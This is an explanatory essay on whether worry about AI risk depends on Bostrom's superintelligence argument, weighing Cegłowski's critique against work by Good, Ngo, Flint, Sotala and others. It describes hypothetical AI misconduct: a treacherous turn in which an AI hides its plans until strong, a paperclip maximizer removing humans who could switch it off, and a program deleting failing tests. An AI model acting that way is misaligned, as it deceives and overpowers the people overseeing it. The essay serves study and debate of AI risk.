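# Does concern about AI risk depend on Bostrom's picture of superintelligence?

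## What is the bundle of beliefs, and where did the question come from?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that such a machine could wipe out humanity. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk voiced similar fears soon afterwards. Others found these fears silly, including the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, who criticized them in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*.

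His targets were "Bostrom-style superintelligence" and, more broadly, "AI alarmism", a critics' term. He mainly attacked a package of ideas: machines that improve themselves, a takeover, nanotechnology, eternal life and the settling of the galaxy. Critics often attribute this whole package, here called "the bundle", to anyone who worries about superintelligence. We don't have to decide whether any of the bundle is true to ask whether a person who worries about capable AI models has to accept it.

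### Six premises and a basket

The talk begins in 1945, with physicists who wondered whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They did the analysis, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. Machine intelligence, Cegłowski says, comes with its own fear of a runaway reaction, and a person needs six premises to share it:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
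2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, and with enough knowledge people could reproduce its behavior in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers still have room to become smaller and faster, by several orders of magnitude.
5. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics, and could move into a redesigned version of itself without going through school again.
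6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, and would keep doing so.

If all this is true, a computer that reaches human-level intelligence can design its own successors, much faster than people could, until it hits some natural limit far above us. Cegłowski illustrates this with a robot whose makers want it to tell jokes. They go home for the weekend, and the robot spends two days optimizing the part of itself that is good at optimizing. On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing. He calls this a caricature of Bostrom's argument and says he wants to vaccinate his audience against the idea.

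The six premises imply a machine of enormous ability, but they don't imply that it would be dangerous. Cegłowski supplies the missing premise later, when he explains that on the alarmists' view an AI's values would not resemble ours unless somebody carefully designed them to. He then disputes both that claim and the premise about self-improvement.

Cegłowski also looks at the believers from outside, as one might look at strangers in robes with an ironclad case for the coming of a UFO. Anyone persuaded by AI risk, he says, must "adopt an entire basket of deplorable beliefs". The first is nanotechnology, since any superintelligence could build tiny machines that abolish scarcity. The same machines could scan and upload brains so that nobody dies, and could perhaps resurrect the dead from other people's memories. Galactic expansion is next, though Cegłowski admits he has never quite understood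 why. Last, he says only that people who expect conscious software and gigantic computers are "likely" to conclude that we already live in a simulation. These beliefs come with a calculation in which trillions of future beings, multiplied by a tiny probability, outweigh malaria, war and everything else.

Cegłowski ends the talk with a different worry, about the machine learning of the near future. He says it raises pressing questions about how people can use it to exploit other people, and how they can carelessly build immoral behavior into automated systems. Surveillance has become a normal part of life, he argues, and the industry that runs this system of social control has let a crazy idea distract it. He quotes a line about people who die of cholera because they contemplate the infinite instead of fixing the drains. He also compares the industry to bomb-makers so absorbed in whether they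 will ignite the atmosphere that they forget they are also making nuclear weapons.

This harsh critic of AI alarmism is a clear example of someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion but is still seriously concerned about AI. He worries about what people do with the technology, and we can't conclude much from that about systems far more capable than those of 2016.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

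The idea at the center of the bundle is half a century older than the talk. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

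Good added that this would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided the machine is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does. The same collection includes his remark that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The idea of an intelligence explosion therefore entered the literature as a reason to hurry, along with a warning about control.

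An *intelligence explosion* now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. A calculation from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how this differs from ordinary fast progress. Goertzel (2015) reprints it in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years and contains infinitely many doublings. No physical process can keep that up, and Yudkowsky has since repudiated parts of the essay, but the basic mechanism, in which the results of research speed up further research, is still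 part of the idea.

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already outperforms every human at every intellectual task. Later versions start with a less capable machine. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom (2013) say the explosion begins with an AI about as skilled as humans at designing AI systems, so superintelligence is the result of the explosion rather than its cause.

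### The argument of Bostrom's book

Bostrom starts from human-level machine intelligence, which the expert surveys he cites define as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. The more common term is now *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. An AGI could take over from a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In the combined surveys, the experts gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Bostrom thought they put too little weight on later dates, but he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence arriving soon after human level.

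His reason is the explosion. As Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarizes it, Bostrom treats growth in intelligence as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of making it smarter still. As long as human developers supply the effort, it grows slowly. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant while effort grows in proportion to intelligence, but at a constant rate if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort.

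In a *fast takeoff*, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in hours to months. People also call it "foom" when a single system does it alone, as Cegłowski's robot does over a weekend. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff more narrowly, as one that takes minutes, hours or days. He urged readers to take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously, but he also wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded", which is directly relevant to how much of his case depends on an intelligence explosion.

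A related term is *discontinuity*, a sudden jump in capability that people had no chance to study in earlier systems. A fast takeoff would cause one, but one could also happen without any machine improving itself. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a "computing overhang", in which the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write and cheap hardware accumulates in the meantime. When someone does write the program, it can immediately run as an enormous number of fast copies.

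Whoever is ahead when the jump comes may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. As a rough comparison, a few hundred Spaniards with superior arms helped bring down an empire in sixteenth-century America. In Bostrom's version, the actor is a single AI project or the AI itself, and it can achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they are.

Before his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2012) set out two theses about the goals of intelligent agents in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein who wants only to count blades of grass, which would be odd but not contradictory. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final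 goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way: to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, become smarter, and gain better technology and more resources.

Together, the two theses imply that a harmless goal can lead an AI to kill people. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from the year the book was published, Bostrom (2014) describes a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might remove humans because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. This sort of failure is generally called *misalignment*, which means that an AI pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The term also covers much milder cases, such as a program that deletes the failing tests when a programmer has asked it to fix the bug.

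Bostrom argues that testing may miss the problem because of a *treacherous turn*: an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong. A passage from the book that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* gives an example. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being charming and earning money, and the better it gets, the happier everyone is. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centers would work more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it; otherwise, it may hide the idea until it does. People would then have drawn the wrong lesson from years of experience in which smarter systems turned out safer. In Bostrom's scenario, a long run of false predictions has by then discredited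 the "alarmists."

The chain ends in catastrophe, and Bostrom's book is about existential risk. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that humanity could survive, as it could a terrible pandemic.

### Where the talk and the book part company

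Most of the beliefs in the bundle, including that people will upload their minds, live forever, spread across the galaxy or inhabit a simulation, are not needed for any step from AGI to catastrophe. Nanotechnology is a little more relevant, because Bostrom imagines tiny factories releasing nerve gas all over the globe as one way a superintelligence might attack. But this is only an example, and the argument would work equally well with another weapon.

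Cegłowski had grounds for the connection, though. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described Bostrom as arguably the leading philosopher of transhumanism, the movement that expects technology to transform human biology and society. Bostrom's book describes the stakes in cosmic terms, and Cegłowski can quote a passage from it about future happiness filling the oceans with tears of joy. Those passages bear on how bad extinction would be, not on how likely it is. Bostrom tried to keep some distance from the rest of the bundle, and his first chapter avoids the word "singularity" because of its "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations".

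Cegłowski also adds consciousness. His paperclip maximizer "becomes sentient", and in his closing plea he contrasts real problems with machines that become self-aware. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom say that a machine could steer the future more effectively than humans without being conscious.

The two also differ on how sure we should be. Cegłowski presents Bostrom as arguing that an explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable" given modest assumptions. Bostrom wrote that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if it had only a moderately small probability. Cegłowski overstates what Bostrom wrote, but the book is partly responsible for that reading. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who knows Bostrom's work well, had the same impression of it. He complains that the chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?" establishes only that doom is possible, while its title and tone suggest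 that it is probable.

Goertzel reduces the outlook of Bostrom and Yudkowsky to six tenets, which run from the possibility of superintelligence, through self-improving machines whose goals drift, to the likely extinction of humanity. He largely agrees with the first four, partly agrees with the fifth, that a superintelligence's goals would have little in common with human values, and hardly agrees at all with the last. Goertzel and Cegłowski each separate beliefs that Bostrom and Yudkowsky combine. Goertzel expects an intelligence explosion but not extinction, while Cegłowski rejects the explosion but still fears AI in human hands.

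Bostrom himself distinguishes the dangers of superintelligence from those of existing software. His example of the latter is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a large seller's algorithm began to unload futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume. The algorithm was built on the assumption that high volume meant a healthy market, so it sold faster. A trillion dollars vanished for a while, until an automatic stop halted trading in the contracts for five seconds and prices recovered. Bostrom calls the story a digression, since the programs were not very intelligent and the threat was "fundamentally different" from his subject. But he still concludes from it that a sensible-looking instruction can do great damage when the assumption behind it fails and the program keeps following it. He returns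 to this theme, as promised, in his paperclip example. Superintelligence does pose different dangers from existing software, but misalignment can occur in both.

Cegłowski's own worries are mostly about *misuse*, which means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as a government using it to read everyone's messages and find dissidents.

### Bostrom since the book

"Alarmist" fits Bostrom less well over time. In 2015, a year before the Zagreb talk, he told IBTimes UK that it would be "a great tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence, and he declined to call himself an optimist or a pessimist. He repeated the thought to UnHerd in 2023. He still wanted more concern about AI than there was, but he had begun to worry that it might overshoot and lead to a permanent ban. Much of the same interview dealt with surveillance. He said AI could let a regime analyze every citizen's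 political opinions at once and perhaps make itself impossible to overthrow, which is close to Cegłowski's closing plea. Bostrom called the feuds between people with different AI concerns "completely unnecessary".

Some readers took the interview as a recantation. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) finds most of the reactions misleading, because people who fear extinction from AI had long agreed that never building it would be a disaster. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that the institute's leadership would consider never building AI the worst catastrophe in history. But Bensinger thought overreaction much less likely than underreaction.

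The latest turn is Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Building superintelligence, he argues there, resembles risky surgery for a fatal condition more than it resembles Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

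(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If medicine could add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same formula would put the limit at one third. The model compares launching now with never launching, so its result isn't a recommendation to run a 97% risk. Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety research advances. In many of those, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he warns in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it leaves out other important factors.

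Bostrom leaves much of Cegłowski's bundle out of the paper, but he still treats the risk of catastrophe as something to weigh carefully. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He sets aside simulation theory, aliens and the moral status of digital minds as "arcane", and says his argument does not need mind uploading. In a footnote, he allows that superintelligence may arrive gradually, with no single moment of launch. The one item he keeps is very long life, which he now counts as a reason to build superintelligence.

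People who take superintelligence equally seriously can disagree about whether to hurry toward it. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström (2026) reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Brundage suggested a narrower inquiry in 2015. He wrote that Bostrom's work has something to teach about the design of less powerful systems even if a dominant superintelligence arises slowly or never, and that governing AI more democratically may matter in any case. How much of the concern carries over to such cases depends on what it means for two claims to be separate. They are *logically* separate if one does not entail the other, *evidentially* separate if evidence for one leaves the other unchanged, and *practically* separate if they call for different action. Two claims can be separate in one sense but not in another. For example, the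 claim that a model could help a novice make a poison does not entail that models will redesign themselves, but a sudden improvement in models' scientific skill might be evidence for both.

Rejecting the intelligence explosion means denying that AI will improve AI at an ever faster rate. Someone who rejects it can still expect progress to continue and machines to overtake people. Which worries about AI remain if one rejects the explosion?

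## Does accepting one belief in the bundle commit you to the others?

Whether a worry about AI survives without belief in an intelligence explosion depends on how the two are connected. The strictest connection is logical. If Anna owns a brown dog, she owns a dog, but learning that she doesn't own a brown dog wouldn't show that she has no dog. Some beliefs in the bundle are connected like this. If a robot redesigns itself over a weekend and takes over the world, then machines can improve themselves. But machines could improve themselves without taking over anything, and a machine could do terrible harm without improving itself.

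Evidence can connect two beliefs that are logically separate. Suppose two friends are coming to dinner on different trains. Either can be late without the other, but if one calls to say that a storm has stopped the trains, you have reason to expect the other to be late too.

Beliefs can also be connected through what they give us reason to do. Someone going on holiday may worry about burglars and burst pipes. These risks are unrelated, but a neighbor who looks in every day helps with both. Bars on the windows help against burglars but make a fire more dangerous. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict in AI policy. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties makes some disasters less likely but concentrates power, which is another danger.

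Cegłowski's claim that a believer must adopt the whole basket is, read literally, about logic. That makes it the easiest to check.

### The basket, item by item

Matthew Gray addressed the claim in MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He wrote that beliefs often cluster because they rest on similar principles, but that they "remain distinct beliefs". A person can think that preventing misalignment is important and also think that galactic expansion is mostly an unprofitable waste or that molecular nanotechnology is unfeasible.

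Bostrom's argument doesn't logically depend on nanotechnology, but expecting superintelligence can still be a reason to expect nanotechnology. Gray concedes that AI should have a major impact on any technology held back mainly by a shortage of thinking. Someone who expects superintelligence should therefore become more confident in nanotechnology if the obstacle is a lack of clever designs, but not if it is chemistry.

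Gray doesn't discuss immortality, but the same reasoning applies. A shortage of good ideas may well be holding back medical progress, so a believer in superintelligence has some reason to expect longer lives. They don't have the same reason to expect the dead to be resurrected from other people's memories, because no amount of intelligence recovers information that no longer exists. Mind uploading could come before superintelligence and help to cause it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists uploading among several ways to build an AI that can start improving itself. The method is to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the model. A person who thinks this is impossible can still believe in the other ways.

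Galactic expansion depends on what space travel costs and what anyone would want out there, and neither affects whether AI is dangerous on Earth. Gray finds the idea that we live in a simulation "deeply questionable" because our universe looks finite in time and continuous or nearly so, and such a universe would be hard to simulate from inside a similar one. Gray would take the idea more seriously if the world looked like Minecraft, a video game made of blocks. Gray still defends work on AI risk, so concern about AI risk doesn't commit anyone to believing that we live in a simulation.

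Gray is right about all of these, but they are peripheral beliefs in the bundle. Gray ends the reply with five propositions and says that giving up any one of them would lead to much more sympathy for Cegłowski's arguments. One is that computing ability can feed self-improvement in a loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years", which would be a fast intelligence explosion. Gray argued for keeping the beliefs distinct but still relied on the most disputed of them, though Gray doesn't say that all concern would vanish without it.

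### Six arguments for AI safety

Other people rely less on Bostrom's picture. At a 2019 conference on beneficial AGI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo was struck by how much the participants' reasons for caring about safety varied. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) separates six arguments, without necessarily endorsing them. The table sorts them by what they assume.

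| Argument | Intelligence explosion? | Superintelligence? | Misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximizers are dangerous.** An AI that pushes hard toward any goal other than exactly ours will seize control. | Yes, or an equally fast gain from extra hardware | Yes | Yes |
| **Target loading.** Even if we knew what we wanted an AI to do, nobody knows how to make it try to do that. | No | Yes, as Ngo words it | Yes |
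| **Prosaic alignment.** AIs built without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence come to dominate the economy, and competition keeps people from correcting them. | No | Only after AIs already dominate | Yes |
| **Human safety.** No human could hold absolute power for very long and still produce a good future. | No | An AI strong enough to give someone that power | No |
| **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** People use obedient AI to make weapons or enforce a tyranny, or trust it with huge projects that nobody has checked. | No | Not in general, but the case about new weapons assumes superhuman skill at science and engineering | No |
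| **Large impacts.** AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the Industrial Revolution, so it is worth learning how to steer it. | No | Only in a stronger version, where humans become the second most intelligent species | No |

If you reject the intelligence explosion, only one of the six arguments, the one about maximizers, loses a premise, and extra hardware could take the explosion's place. If you reject misalignment, three of the six still work. But all six assume AGI, so they give little reason to worry about weaker systems. The misuse argument comes closest to giving one, since people could use AI to hack critical infrastructure well before any machine can do a scientist's whole job.

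Ngo says that a person can believe any one of the six arguments without believing any of the others, which is nearly right. You could think, for example, that engineers will learn to give an AI whatever goal they choose, but that nobody will ever write down the right goal. You would then accept the argument about maximizers and reject target loading. The exception is the claim that AI will have a large impact, because the other arguments can hardly hold without it. You can't deny that claim and still expect AIs to seize control of the planet or take over the economy. Ngo also admits that the categories are subjective and overlap a good deal, and that most of the arguments come from the one about maximizers or build on it.

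That history worries Ngo. He writes that when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, it is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. People who spent years predicting an intelligence explosion, and now say AI will be just as dangerous without one, can expect this criticism.

Ngo answers with a comparison that he credits to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, a person could have feared that governments would use them on purpose, that someone would set them off by accident, that they would cause a far larger chain reaction than expected, or that they would destabilize politics. The fear of a runaway chain reaction, which is close to the one Cegłowski opens his talk with, proved unfounded. The other three were good reasons to worry, and would have been even if the same people had believed all four. Although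 the comparison doesn't show that the arguments about AI are good, it does show that people can have both true and false arguments for the same worry, so we have to check each argument separately.

### The least one has to believe

Alex Flint went further than Ngo and looked for the smallest set of beliefs that would justify concern. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) assumes nothing about whether AIs will have goals or act as agents, whether takeoff will be fast or slow, or whether there will be one powerful system or many.

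Flint starts by observing that every powerful system so far has needed people as parts. A court can't issue a summons without judges and clerks, and Google's search engine would stop without the people who maintain its data centers and power supply. A rover on Mars can do a few things by itself, but it influences the future only through the humans who collect its data. AI may soon give us systems that have power over life on the planet without needing people as parts. Flint thinks that alone is a reason to pay attention.

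Flint bases the step from attention to concern on the growth of human power. People are good at improving things they can tinker with, such as airplanes and cookware, but they haven't been able to tinker with human minds. Once a powerful system contains no humans, every part of it is open to improvement, so the people who control such systems should gain power over years or decades. They might hold that power for minutes before losing it to a self-improving machine, or for decades, or forever. Flint argues that we needn't decide which, because the risk of human extinction has grown along with human power over the past ten thousand years. He leaves AI out of that trend to avoid circular reasoning. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to reshape the world at will.

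Flint then asks whether anyone is already managing the problem. Companies were releasing machine learning systems at just the pace that ordinary economic incentives would produce. It would be a strange coincidence if this were also the wisest pace, so he takes it as a sign that nobody was choosing the pace. Finally, claiming that nothing can be done would require ruling out every possible course of action, and hardly anyone understands AI development well enough to do that.

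The argument's weak point is its historical evidence. Most of the rise in extinction risk comes from a few recent inventions, above all nuclear weapons, and so few cases are a weak basis for predicting the effects of a new technology. Flint grants that quick gains in power have sometimes made people safer. The argument would also apply to anything else that made humans powerful quickly, so we can't use it to judge how dangerous AI is, or whether the danger would be extinction or something humanity could survive.

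Flint also describes the change of reasons that Ngo warned about. He writes that people in the field stopped resting their case on a fast takeoff because the situation looked concerning with or without one, not because they had found the idea wrong. This need not be motivated reasoning. If a new argument merely drops one of the old premises, anyone who accepted the old argument was already committed to the new one. Replacing a failed premise with a new one is more suspicious. Flint does some of both, since he drops the fast takeoff and agency but adds the claim about history, which needs its own evidence. He also concludes only that AI deserves concern and some effort, which is weaker than Bostrom's conclusion that the default outcome is doom.

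### What happens to the risk without an explosion

Some simple arithmetic shows how two beliefs can be logically separate and still affect each other. The numbers here are invented. Let an intelligence explosion have a probability of 0.1. If it happens, let the probability of a catastrophe be 0.5, and if it doesn't, 0.05. The total probability of catastrophe is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095.

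Now suppose somebody proves that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The probability of catastrophe drops to 0.05. That removes nearly half the risk, but few people would consider the remaining one-in-twenty chance negligible.

The example also supports the view that the explosion makes AI risk special. The explosion has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, yet it produces more than half of the total risk. But the example treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If those that follow an explosion tend to end in extinction, while humanity would survive the others, the explosion accounts for much more of what is at stake than its share of the total risk.

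Most of the disagreement is about the 0.05. Someone who thinks that AI without an explosion is almost harmless might put 0.001 there instead. The total risk is then 0.0509, and ruling out the explosion reduces it to about a fiftieth of that. That person can conclude, without making a logical mistake, that refuting the explosion would refute nearly all AI risk. But to support this conclusion, a critic also needs separate evidence that very capable AI would be safe without an explosion.

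### Long chains and many routes

Critics can also make the risk look small by counting the steps it requires. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, even if it makes the story more vivid. The catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's model requires six conditions. It must be possible for an AI to improve itself into superintelligence, someone must build an AI that can start doing so, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe goals. If each condition has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each, it is below 2%.

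This is good reasoning about one scenario. Barrett and Baum modeled only catastrophes that come from self-improving AI, and they assigned no probabilities even to those. They drew their model as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant might fail. Some branches meet at an "and", where everything below has to go wrong, and others at an "or", where one failure is enough. The six conditions meet at an "and", but several of them have many "or" branches underneath. For instance, people could build the first self-improving AI in several ways, and could fail to contain it in several ways.

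Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without being superintelligent. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala agrees with critics that the usual story has "lots of burdensome details", but thinks it is interesting only because a superintelligence would, by assumption, have the abilities it needs to take over the world. An AI that had just those abilities and was mediocre at everything else would be as dangerous. Sotala calls them "crucial capabilities" and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. How good an AI would have to be at them depends on the world's defenses. Even a person with human intelligence, Sotala notes, could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal. The chapter that the post summarizes, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues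 that dangerous capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrow AI and full superintelligence.

A catastrophe doesn't require world domination either. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one big enough to pose a risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. In one of his scenarios, many groups build AIs that are badly aligned and not very powerful. Each AI calculates that a stronger rival may attack first, so it attacks while its chances of success are still poor, and several of them do enormous damage before people contain them. So a treacherous turn could come long before any AI had a decisive strategic advantage.

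*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them, and that a disaster that can come about in several ways is at least as likely as the most likely of those ways. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats existential risk from power-seeking AI as a chain of six conditions, while Nate Soares of MIRI treats it as a set of conditions, any of which could be fatal. Both are simplifications, because real disasters mix the two structures. The probability of a long chain isn't always tiny. Carlsmith puts the risk at more than 10% by 2070, which six conditions can produce if each has a probability of about 68% given the ones before it.

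It would be just as wrong to pile up routes until catastrophe looks certain. Take three routes with a 5% chance each, again as an illustration. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But they may have a shared cause, like the storm that delays both trains. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody learns to control capable AI. In that case, let each route have a 25% chance, and otherwise none. Each route still has an overall chance of 5%, but the chance of at least one is now

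0.2 × (1 − 0.75³) ≈ 0.116,

or about 12%. If the routes always happened together, it would be only 5%. A shared cause lowers the total, but it also makes each failure more alarming. In this example, as soon as one route leads to disaster, the chance of each of the others jumps from 5% to 25%.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps that share a cause can make a chain look less likely than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". For example, a model with useful skills for writing malware is likely to have useful skills for evading detection too, so multiplying the two separate probabilities underestimates the chance of an attack that needs both. Ignoring these correlations can mislead both critics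 who multiply steps and alarmists who add up routes. Jackson and colleagues also warn that many estimates may be lower bounds, because a model can cover only some of the possible scenarios.

One route can also lead into another. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can rule out at least the fastest version of that later step, but not the gradual acquisition of power.

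### Do the stakes have to be astronomical?

The last item in Cegłowski's basket, the calculation about trillions of future beings, belongs to longtermism, a family of views that give great weight to how humanity's long-term future goes. Some longtermists hold that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. On that view, even a tiny risk of extinction can justify almost any expense.

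Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think this argument would justify too much. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they note that it could require a government to build remote or underground colonies whose residents are trained to restart civilization and live permanently cut off from everyone else. Voters would never accept such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley ask what governments should spend on preventing catastrophes if future generations don't matter at all.

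In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind American agencies apply to road safety. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, which is more than half of humanity. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

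Next they propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they suppose, lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything now and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount that benefit by 7% a year:

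$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The measures are worth the money, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

The calculation depends most on the reduction of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible but have not measured. The result also covers three dangers together, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, though, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. A person can be quite skeptical about AI risk and still think that reduction is achievable.

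Astronomical stakes start to matter when the probability is extremely small. By the same arithmetic, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk over the decade would be worth about $650 million to Americans, and eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth about $650,000. Someone who thinks AI risk is that small has to count trillions of future people to justify spending billions on it, but someone who puts the risk at 1% doesn't. Bostrom doesn't rely on those future people in the 2026 paper either.

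This separates concern about AI risk from longtermism but not from superintelligence. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, and it doesn't distinguish between futures with and without an intelligence explosion. Shulman and Thornley sketch how things might go wrong without self-improvement. AI systems hide their real goals until they are "collectively powerful enough" to defeat any human response, which would still require very capable machines.

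### Which beliefs go together in experts' minds

People may tend to hold certain beliefs together even when none of them logically requires the others. Severin Field looked for such patterns among AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

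The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", experts who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others were overstating the catastrophic risks. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", experts expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts in the first cluster also wanted AGI sooner than those in the second.

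| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
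| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

The clusters are loose. If 77% of the experts thought that researchers should be concerned and 43% thought that people overstate the risks, then at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, but dividing people into believers and skeptics overlooks it.

Of the experts, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. This belief is peripheral to the bundle, and Field found that it correlated very little with the experts' other answers, so it hardly belonged to either cluster. Safety researchers agreed with it more strongly than academics did, with an average of 4.3 against 3.3, but there were at most ten or so safety researchers, most from the fellowship program that supported the survey. So we shouldn't make much of that gap, or of any other comparison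 between the groups.

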